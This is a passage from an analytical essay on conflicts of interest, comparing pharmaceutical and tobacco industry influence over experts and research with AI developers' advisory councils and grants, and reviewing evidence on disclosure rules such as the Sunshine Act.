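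Some of the influence is probably real, though. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of US government-funded scientists in which 15.5% admitted changing a study's design, methods or results because of pressure from a funder.

The evidence on advisers applies more directly to a council like OpenAI's. When the FDA is unsure about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties to any affected company. The last column below converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming members without ties would have split evenly.

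| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value | Votes for the sponsor, if untied members split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the ties had no effect. There was good evidence that members tied only to the sponsor leaned towards it, but no clear evidence that members who also worked for its competitors did. The wider ties may still have caused some bias, because an odds ratio of 1.16 is compatible with a modest bias and is not very far from 1.49. The figure for advisory boards is much larger. Either advising one company made people favour it, or companies picked advisers who already liked their drugs.

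Pham-Kanter's possible explanations for the members with several ties are that they depend less on any one company or that they were a different sort of expert in the first place. She told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned that simply counting ties would exclude good advisers along with bad ones.

Other research has found that conflicts of interest matter less. A 2006 study of committee votes found a relationship between conflicts and voting that its lead author called "small" in testimony to the FDA for the consumer group CSPI (2024). *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another paper, which argued that members' conflicts have little practical effect on committees' decisions. This can be true even if individual members are biased, since a few votes will not change a lopsided result.

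Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence on public speakers at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to testify in the drug's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Companies have a reason to help supportive patients attend, and this selection may explain much of the association.

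### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

A liaison talks to doctors about a drug that already exists, while a developer's clinicians help to make the product. If a liaison misleads a neurologist, the neurologist can still read the drug's approved label, ask a colleague or notice that the patient isn't improving. If a chatbot's policy on delusions is wrong, its answer goes directly to someone who may be frightened, with no doctor in between. The work of a developer's clinicians is easier to check in one way, because any hospital can send test messages to a chatbot, while nobody can replay a liaison's conversation with a doctor.

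This difference also limits what a developer can copy from drug companies, which keep medical staff away from sales staff. Keeping psychologists away from engineers would protect the psychologists from commercial pressure, but it would also prevent them from influencing the model. It would be more sensible to separate the work of improving a model from the decision about whether it is safe enough to release. A psychologist who helps write a policy has to work with the product team every day, but whoever judges the finished model should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on how many people use it.

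The second large difference is that drugs need approval before they are sold. A drug company must satisfy the FDA that a drug is safe and effective for each use it intends to promote, which gave prosecutors a fixed standard to hold Parke-Davis to. Many of the company's methods were criminal only because they promoted unapproved uses. General chatbots have no list of approved uses, so OpenAI's critics have to argue in court that a product was defective or a safety claim unfounded, rather than point to a use that a regulator never allowed.

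An AI developer has less need to disguise a sales pitch as a request for advice. Parke-Davis staged consultants' meetings because it could not legally advertise gabapentin for pain, whereas OpenAI can tell the public directly what ChatGPT does. An AI company is more likely to misuse its advisers by displaying their names, as the guest-authored papers did, to suggest that they support decisions they had little part in.

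The lesson about reporting lines does apply to AI companies. The liaisons' managers at Parke-Davis reported to a medical department that barely supervised them, so it is not enough to know that a developer's psychiatrist works in "safety" rather than "product". It would be more useful to know who sets the psychiatrist's targets and who decides whether they are promoted.

The scarcity of reports from Parke-Davis's meetings suggests a simple way to check an advisory council. If its members regularly meet the company's teams, there should be written advice and a response from the company. OpenAI says its council influenced the parental controls and the wording of messages to parents, which is more than prosecutors found for most of Parke-Davis's meetings.

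Study 329 has a close parallel in the guides developers write to define a risky conversation. If a guide classifies a teenager's remark about not wanting to wake up as "low mood" instead of "possible suicidal intent", every later percentage will look better, even if the clinicians rate each answer honestly. Outsiders could check for this if developers released their definitions and a sample of borderline conversations with personal details removed.

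Joint guidance for parents and clinicians, like that planned by OpenAI and the American Psychological Association, is the work that most resembles medical affairs. It reaches readers through a professional body they trust more than the company. Parke-Davis helped plan the pain course, while the course materials suggested that the company had no control. There is no sign of anything similar here, but the finished guidance should still name whoever approved the final text.

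The statistics are harder to apply to AI companies. FDA committee members vote in public on a company's drug at a regulator's request, while members of OpenAI's council advise the company in private and cast no votes, so the odds ratio of 4.97 should not be applied to them. The finding about multiple ties gives some reason to prefer advisers who work with several developers, but it comes from only one study, and the developers might all want the same lenient standard. Researchers could run a study like Ahn and colleagues' on chatbots, comparing safety evaluations by authors who have ties to the developer with evaluations by authors who don't.

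They would have to work quickly, because a developer may replace its main model several times in one year. Eight years passed between Franklin's departure from Parke-Davis and the company's guilty plea, and gabapentin was the same drug throughout. After a similar delay, documents from an AI developer would describe safeguards that were long out of use.

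## Tobacco-funded science and the selection of agreeable experts

Parke-Davis told many of its paid speakers what to say. American tobacco companies sometimes did the same, but they also found that a scientist could be useful while saying what he believed. They only had to choose which scientists and which questions to fund. An AI developer could do this through an advisory council or a grant programme without meaning to, even if every expert involved was honest.

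### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

In the early 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes fell. John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm, convinced the chiefs of the biggest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later.

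The companies announced the committee in an advertisement in 448 newspapers. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes its promise of an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The scientists who joined the board were well respected, and by 1993 the council had given out more than $223 million in research grants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). Some of the money went to outstanding work. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* notes that the council boasted of having helped fund Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel Prize-winning research in immunology.

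Whistleblowers and lawsuits later made millions of the companies' internal documents public. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero uses them to argue that the companies founded the committee as a public relations effort, to persuade people that nobody had proved smoking dangerous.

### What the lawyers controlled

The advisory board reviewed many, but not all, of the council's grants. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions themselves, awarding money for "special projects" without asking the board. Bero puts the total for these projects from 1972 to 1991 at $14.6 million or more. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that their purpose was to find "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses".

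In 1981, for example, the council turned down Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University. The lawyers then gave him special-project money to study genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't think there had been any restrictions on what he found, and that "there was no quid pro quo". He may well have been right, because the lawyers had no need to restrict him if they had picked him for interests that already suited them.

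*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (*JAMA*, 1995), an analysis of the Brown & Williamson papers, concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of projects.

Pepples also explained why the companies preferred to fund research through the council rather than do it themselves. A cigarette maker needed to know what scientists were discovering, but if its own laboratory found that cigarettes caused cancer, the result could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit".

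The companies did not control everything, though. In 1977 Pepples was alarmed to learn that the council had funded an attempt to produce tumours in mice by injecting them with condensed tobacco smoke. Neither he nor the other industry lawyers he mentioned had known about it. The experiment is evidence against the view of Stanton Glantz, a medical professor and longtime critic of the industry, that the council was "just a sham".

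### How sound research helped the industry

The council's grants were useful in court whatever the research found. At a 1990 Mississippi trial over whether a cigarette maker was liable for harm to a smoker, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received grants from the council.

The choice of research subjects also helped the industry. The council spent most of its money on research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In 1959, its scientific director listed heredity first among its research areas. A study of why lung cancer runs in families can be accurate and important, but a newspaper reader who hears mainly about such studies may come to think of cigarettes as just one of many possible causes.

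Philosophers of science call it industrial distraction when a company draws attention away from its product by funding or promoting real research on other causes of a harm. A second tobacco research body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies founded in 1988, was a particularly clear example. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, and 70% of those were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives approved the rest, and almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke. Independent review was therefore mostly limited to projects whose results posed little threat to the companies.

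Some of this work suited the industry and was also dishonest. One of the centre's studies concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found that the study used altered and fabricated data.

A 1998 legal settlement closed both research bodies, but two years later Philip Morris set up a new grant programme with a similar structure. Three of its six advisory board members had worked with the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2006 a court banned American tobacco companies from re-creating the old bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

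Scientists argued for years about whether to accept the money. *Science* interviewed scores of researchers for "Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate." Defenders said that no-strings grants for peer-reviewed work were crucial support for young researchers who couldn't get federal funding. Critics replied that the industry could use even independent researchers to suggest that the dangers of smoking were still in doubt. Both sides could be right, because individual grants can produce good studies while many grants together give the public a distorted picture of what scientists think.

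### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 two official American reports had concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes disease. But review articles, which summarise the research for doctors and policymakers, kept reaching different conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 of them to find out why.

Of these reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39. Those authors had written 31 reviews in total, so 94% of their reviews found no harm, compared with 13% (10 of 75) of the reviews by everyone else.

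Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, peer-review status, subject and year. Industry ties were the only factor clearly associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Bero later described this as "about 90 times more likely", a common confusion of odds with probability. The odds were about 90 times as high, but 94% is only about seven times 13%. The interval is wide because only two of the affiliated reviews disagreed with the rest, but even its lower end is very large by the standards of medical research.

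The estimate for review quality was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Still, the study suggests that editors would not have solved the problem by rejecting poor reviews. Barnes and Bero also could not tell whether the industry's money had changed authors' minds or had gone to people who already doubted the danger. Either way, a doctor who read three reviews by industry-affiliated authors would probably have been told in all three that passive smoking was harmless.

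### Smoking and schizophrenia

The tobacco companies also took an interest in psychiatry. People with psychiatric disorders buy up to 44% of the cigarettes sold in the United States, according to *Cigarette Smoking and Schizophrenia*, and smoking is especially common among people with schizophrenia.

In the 1950s, researchers noticed that patients with schizophrenia smoked heavily but seemed to get little lung cancer. Tobacco companies hoped this would ease people's fears about cigarettes. But the researchers had often measured cancer deaths as a share of all deaths, and these patients died young of many other causes. If cancer kills 10 people in each of two groups, and other causes kill 40 in the first and 90 in the second, cancer accounts for 20% of deaths in the first group but only 10% in the second.

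Tobacco companies later became interested in self-medication, the theory that people with schizophrenia smoke because nicotine relieves their symptoms. Prochaska, Hall and Bero (2008) searched the industry's documents on the subject and found 28 research proposals concerning schizophrenia, seven of which the industry had funded. Prochaska, Das and Young-Wolff (2016), in *Smoking, Mental Illness, and Public Health*, report that all seven set out to find self-medicating effects. The 21 unfunded proposals were largely about how many patients smoked, how smoking harmed them and what happened when they stopped.

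Luck is a very poor explanation for this. Even if half of the 28 proposals had been about self-medication, a funder choosing seven at random would have picked seven on that topic about once in 345 tries. The self-medication proposals might in principle have been the best science, but at least some researchers knew what the companies wanted to hear. One applicant told the industry that showing tobacco to be an efficient form of self-medication would be a "significant bonus" for it.

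Self-medication was a reasonable hypothesis, and a psychiatrist could have studied it out of concern for patients. It also gave hospitals a reason not to help patients quit smoking, because many clinicians feared that quitting would make them worse. Prochaska and colleagues cite an analysis of 26 studies in which people who quit became less anxious and depressed, whether or not they had a psychiatric diagnosis. Tobacco kills roughly 520,000 people in the United States each year, and more than 200,000 of them have a mental illness. Their doctors would have had better information if the companies had funded some of the other 21 proposals, though nobody can say how many of these people would have quit as a result.

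### How selection works without corruption

Industrial selection means shifting the balance of expert opinion by supporting experts who already hold convenient views, without changing anyone's mind. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled it mathematically in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their model works roughly like this:

1. A community of scientists wants to know which of two treatments is better. They run experiments, share the results and adjust their beliefs.
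2. They use different methods, and some of these make the company's treatment look better than it is.
3. The company gives money to scientists who already use those methods. They carry on as before but can now run more experiments.
4. Their results become a larger share of the evidence, so their colleagues' beliefs shift as well.
5. Some scientists leave, and the newcomers who replace them tend to adopt the methods of the most productive laboratories.

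The community can end up preferring the worse treatment even though everyone has reported their results honestly. Much of the harm comes from the last step, because universities and public funders reward productivity without knowing that the company paid for it.

Funding could change a field's methods within a few generations of researchers. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers who study chatbots and loneliness, 20 ask users how they feel straight after a conversation, and 80 follow users for a year. The first method usually makes the chatbot look better. A developer funds the 20, who then each publish twice as many papers as each of the others. If every new generation of researchers chooses its methods in proportion to the papers it reads, the ratio of the first method to the second doubles each generation, from 1:4 to 1:2, then 1:1, then 2:1. After three generations, two-thirds of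 the field uses the first method.

Holman and Bruner had in mind a real example, research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that these drugs were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became leaders in their field. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that some of them also increased the number of deaths.

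Selection is even easier when a company only wants advice. Suppose ten honest experts rate the risk of a product from 1 to 10 and each gives a different number, so their average is 5.5. If the company appoints the four who gave the lowest ratings, the average on its council is 2.5. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, and all four can truthfully say the company has never told them what to think.

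A council can be skewed even if the company doesn't choose its members. If the three most worried experts refuse on principle to work with the company, the other seven have an average rating of 4. A council drawn at random from those seven would, on average, be much less worried than the profession as a whole. This is awkward for clinicians who think their profession should refuse to work with developers, because a partial boycott makes the councils milder.

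Experts are often called "captured" when they steadily serve the interests of the industry they advise. Selecting agreeable experts can lead to capture even when no critic has gone quiet, which is the sign people tend to look for.

### From tobacco to technology

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which first circulated in 2020, is the best-known early comparison between tobacco and technology companies. It is named after Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might speak against smoking restrictions. Abdalla and Abdalla list four things that tobacco companies gained from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' decisions, influence over what scientists studied, and a way to find sympathetic academics. They argue that large technology companies can gain the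 same things.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 33 who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share was the same among professors who worked on AI of any kind (48 of 83), so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general. The figures are good evidence that researchers depended on the companies' money, but weak evidence that the companies selected agreeable experts. To show selection, one would need to know whether the funded ethicists held milder opinions than the others before they received the money.

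In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that industry manipulation of technology research is already well under way. Most of their examples come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some kinds of data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies have the strongest reason to hide a finding when fixing the problem would make them unprofitable. Asbestos makers and oil companies were in that position.

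**Selective publication.** Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts in 2020, but hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published study in which Facebook reported that a measure against hate speech had failed, though they suspect that some had. They can't prove this because only Facebook has the records.

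When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to wellbeing, they accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1. In a later project with academics on possible harms to democracy, the team used a much stricter test, which corrected for the number of questions asked. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who had stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and an equivalent figure of 0.076 after it. The team did not count this result as significant, though it would have met the standard used for benefits. Correcting for many questions is good practice, but the two kinds of study should have used the same standard.

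Many experiments also involve giving up a platform for just a few weeks. If the harm builds up over years, such a short break may not undo it. Research on emotional dependence would have the same problem. Someone who has spent a year confiding in a chatbot instead of their friends will not get those friends back during two weeks without it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had done no harm.

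Facebook produced a study arguing that users' own choices did more to cause political polarisation than its algorithm. Even independent researchers often end up studying users, because companies have shared data on what people post but very little on how the product selects what they see. In one current project, Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenagers but has barred them from asking which posts the teenagers saw. The laboratories therefore could not discover anything like what Meta found in its own research, where content close to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers.

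An outside observer of Meta's election project called it "independence by permission". The academics could choose their own colleagues from a group that had already worked with Meta, and Meta had to approve every experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want editors and journalists to stop treating results from such projects as equal to fully independent work, and they complain that many of the academics involved don't disclose their ties. They don't want to end the projects, which can give researchers data they would otherwise never see.

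### Do the councils and grants of AI developers fit?

Three of the original eight members of OpenAI's wellbeing council had publicly warned about chatbots. OpenAI could easily have found less worried experts if it had wanted only agreeable advisers.

The choice of specialisms can also affect which objections a company hears. The council had no specialist in suicide prevention, and someone who treats suicidal patients may raise quite different objections to ChatGPT from someone who studies screen time, even if both are equally critical of it.

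The membership of a single council can't show whether a company selected agreeable experts, because a council with few critics could easily arise by chance. Suppose half of all qualified experts think chatbots need much tighter limits. A company that drew eight experts at random would get two or fewer of these critics about 14% of the time. If five developers each drew a council this way, independently of one another, the chance that all five would have so few critics is about 1 in 16,000. Researchers could do this test now for any adviser who has published, by scoring what each one wrote before the appointment and comparing the scores with a survey of the profession.

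Only the companies have the rest of the evidence. A developer could publish how many experts it approached and how many refused. Without the number of refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether a company avoids critics or critics decline to work with it.

The schizophrenia study is a useful model for judging research grants because its main finding depended on the rejected proposals. OpenAI had to reject most of the applications for its grants on AI and mental health. It could publish the number of applications and awards for each subject without naming anyone. If 200 people had proposed to study whether ChatGPT's memory or warm tone makes users dependent, and none had received a grant, the pattern would be obvious. If their success rate had been average, OpenAI would have a good answer to its critics. With pooled funding, several companies would pay and an independent body, rather than the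 developer, would choose which projects to fund.

OpenAI's planned guidance on overreliance with the American Psychological Association partly resembles research that shifts attention to the user. Families need this advice, but a parent who reads only about a teenager's habits may not ask why the chatbot ended its last message with another question. The guidance could easily include a page on the chatbot features that keep people talking.

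OpenAI's safety reports raise the question of selective publication. In October 2025 the company reported large improvements in all three areas of mental health it measured. A reader can't tell whether these came from the first changes it tried or the tenth, or whether an earlier attempt made the model worse.

### Where the tobacco comparison fails

Abdalla and Abdalla call their tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect" and admit that they chose it partly because people react so strongly to tobacco. They had found that well-meaning colleagues could not see how funding might influence research until they imagined a cigarette company paying for it. The analogy is a fair way to get someone to consider the problem but a poor way to judge how serious it is, because people's disgust at tobacco comes largely from what cigarettes do to smokers.

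Unlike cigarettes, which harm smokers even when they work as intended, chatbots that work well may do a great deal of good, for example by calming someone at night when nobody else is awake. Research on these benefits is therefore not a distraction in itself, and a regulator would need it to judge whether a restriction did more harm than good. It becomes misleading if a company uses lenient methods to look for benefits and strict ones to look for harms, as Meta seems to have done.

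Developers have also published figures that embarrass them. OpenAI volunteered its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and reported how often an earlier version of GPT-5 had fallen short in difficult conversations about suicide. Tobacco companies, by contrast, withheld damaging results. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish the finding. OpenAI deserves credit for its candour, although it released the old model's poor score together with a much better one for the new model. A company would deserve more credit for publishing a bad result before it had a solution.

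An advisory council also differs from a campaign to deny harm. The tobacco companies paid scientists around the world to "keep the controversy alive", a phrase from one industry meeting. OpenAI set up its council to help improve ChatGPT's behaviour, which more or less conceded that the behaviour needed improving. It denies in court that ChatGPT caused particular deaths, but nothing public suggests that it pays its advisers to agree. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. They point out that outsiders know the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits exposed their documents.

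The most important difference from tobacco may be that an AI developer can repair its product. No cigarette company could stop smoking from causing cancer, so every honest study threatened the whole business. If a psychologist finds that ChatGPT answers suicidal users badly, OpenAI can retrain it and keep its customers, so it has good reason to want to know. It has much less reason to want to know if lonely people become lonelier because the chatbot is so pleasant to talk to, since the remedy would be to make it less pleasant or cut conversations short, and some customers might leave. If industrial selection is happening at AI developers, it is more likely to be found in research on dependence than in research on suicide.

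## What disclosure does and does not do

The pain course that Parke-Davis paid for listed its teachers as having no significant financial affiliation. An honest list would have been better, though it is less clear how much good it would have done. Disclosure means telling readers, users or regulators about an expert's ties to a company. It is usually the first remedy people propose for a conflict of interest, and sometimes the only one they adopt.

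People want disclosure for different reasons. Readers want to know when to discount an expert's advice. Reformers hope experts will turn down money if they have to admit to it. Researchers want records that show how money and opinion are related across a profession. A disclosure rule can serve one of these aims well and fail at the others.

### Whether a warning protects the person advised

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. They made each of 147 students either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made a guess. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

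Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For some of these, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results:

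| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

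Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more on average, but the suggestions were $4 higher. These estimators made larger errors than those who were not warned and earned about a fifth less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

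Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

In the coin experiment, people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and a sensible estimator who discounted it ended up further away. Cain therefore describes a second experiment with 261 people that used house prices, which participants could judge much better. Each estimator also kept the same adviser throughout. The four houses had sold for about $190,000, and advisers with a conflict suggested $236,138 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators earned $1.37 per house without disclosure and $0.87 with it,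 and this time the difference was significant.

Later results are mixed. A repeat of the house experiment again produced more exaggerated advice after disclosure, but at least two other experiments found no sign of moral licensing. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure appears most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. They say disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. The same seems true for clinicians who advise AI developers, since most of them probably believe what they say, and a reader has no obvious lie to correct for.

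The advisers in these experiments were strangers with no professional reputation to protect, so a psychiatrist on OpenAI's council may not behave as they did. The estimators' difficulty seems more general, because a reader who sees a note about payment learns that the advice may be too favourable, but not by how much.

In an invented example, a reader thinks a chatbot is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Experts without ties would endorse 90% of safe chatbots and 20% of unsafe ones, so an endorsement from one of them should raise the reader's estimate that the chatbot is safe from 50% to about 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If paid experts endorse 90% of safe chatbots but 50% of unsafe ones, their endorsement should raise it only to about 64%. To make that adjustment, the reader needs to know how often paid experts endorse unsafe products, and nobody has measured that rate for AI.

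### The pressure to go along

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and had one person in each pair advise the other on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A offered clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the other person chose die B.

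When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of the people they advised chose the worse die, compared with 76% when they disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they also felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it, because they knew the adviser would lose a prize if they did, which made the disclosure something like a request for a favour. In a second experiment with more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share choosing the worse die from 30% to 75%.

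The stakes were still small, and someone choosing a treatment might be less willing to please a stranger. But *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found a related problem in medical scenarios, where people worried that refusing advice after a disclosure would signal distrust.

Someone who reads about OpenAI's council on a web page probably feels none of this pressure, since they will never meet its members. But a patient might feel it when a psychiatrist who advises OpenAI recommends ChatGPT for use between appointments and mentions the tie, because the patient may not want to seem suspicious. Sah and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When written instructions revealed the conflict, and the adviser did not know the other person had seen them, 53% chose the worse die, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it. People also felt less pressure when they could decide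 in private or change their minds later. The patient would therefore do better to read about the tie on the clinic's website and decide at home.

### How doctors read a funding statement

Doctors have more practice than students at judging evidence, but they don't use disclosures consistently either. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors descriptions of hypothetical drug trials and found that disclosing industry funding lowered their opinion of a trial whether or not it was well designed. Some scepticism about a well-designed trial is reasonable, since the company may have hidden another with unfavourable results, but a doctor who ignores good evidence may deny a patient a useful drug.

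Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found almost no reaction to disclosure. They sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an invented antipsychotic. The 395 who completed the survey gave it almost the same credibility score with a funding disclosure (4.64 out of 10) as without one (4.76). The psychiatrists agreed, with an average score of 8 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply that belief to the summary they read.

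In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries drawn from 75 real trials. Adding both the funding source and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval, a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4). The researchers had designed their study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

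These experiments give little reason to expect that a footnote mentioning a fee will lead parents or journalists to correctly discount a psychologist's praise for a chatbot.

### The Sunshine Act and Open Payments

The United States has a much more ambitious form of disclosure for medicine. Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Since August 2013, the law has required makers of drugs, devices and other medical products to report what they give doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting and speaking fees, research money, travel and meals. A government agency publishes the reports on a website called Open Payments. Since 2021, companies have also had to report payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians.

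Companies have to file the reports, so the register is large and does not depend on what doctors remember or choose to admit. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) reports that 57% of eligible US physicians received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022.

The evidence that publicity discourages payments is less clear. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. After the federal law took effect, the number of doctors who accepted meals from four large drug companies fell in the neighbouring states by nearly 900 a year relative to each of the two states with earlier laws. Travel payments showed no clear change. The study could not include consulting and speaking fees, the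 payments most like an AI developer's fees to its advisers, because the older records did not define them consistently.

Larger payments seem to have continued despite disclosure. Lexchin reports that from 2014 to 2018 the share of physicians with industry payments fell in every specialty, while the total value of payments remained roughly stable. Doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to receive as much or more. Perhaps doctors give up free lunches to avoid embarrassment but keep large consulting contracts because they have much more to lose.

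The evidence on patients' treatment is weaker still. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, checked whether nurse practitioners and similar clinicians prescribed more generic drugs once companies had to report payments to them. Their share of generics rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to physicians' (23 prescriptions in 10,000), which Nadeem and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions, so the share had limited room to rise. Some states had earlier gone beyond disclosure and banned gifts. *From symbolism to substance*, a review of the state laws, cites research in which gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

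### Why payments from AI developers are not in the register

OpenAI does not have to report what it pays a psychiatrist to rate ChatGPT's answers. The eCFR's *§ 403.902 Definitions* places the federal reporting duty on an "applicable manufacturer", broadly a company that makes a covered drug, device, biological product or medical supply. To be covered, a product must be one that public programmes such as Medicare can pay for, and a device must also need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but a general chatbot meets neither condition.

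A developer could come under the Act if the agency cleared its mental-health chatbot as a device and Medicare could pay for it. Even then, the developer would not have to report payments to psychologists, who provide much of the expertise that developers use, or the salaries of doctors it employs.

Anyone can look up whether a psychiatrist who advises an AI company has accepted a $20 lunch from a drug company, but not whether the AI company pays that psychiatrist $100,000 a year.

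### What researchers found without a register

The strongest argument for Open Payments is that it lets outsiders check the conflicts of interest that experts declare. Lexchin cites a comparison of the register with the declarations of 270 doctors who wrote clinical guidelines published in 2020. Companies had reported paying 101 doctors who declared no conflict of interest. Only four doctors had accurately declared a tie. In another study, 55 of the 92 US physicians who worked on the 2022 revision of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses had received industry payments.

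No such register exists for technology companies, so Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, had to reconstruct the ties. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched an open catalogue of research and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They counted a tie if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, Meta, Google, Microsoft or X had funded or employed the author, or the author had written a paper with one of its employees.

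They found a tie for at least one author in 49% of the papers. Readers could find a link to industry in only 20% of the published articles, so fewer than half of the papers with ties revealed them. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Papers with ties also received roughly twice as much attention, on average, from other researchers, journalists and policymakers.

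Only 21% of the authors had ties to the companies, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors who had written six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. A young researcher can still do independent work on social media, but the well-known experts a journalist is likely to call have usually worked with the companies.

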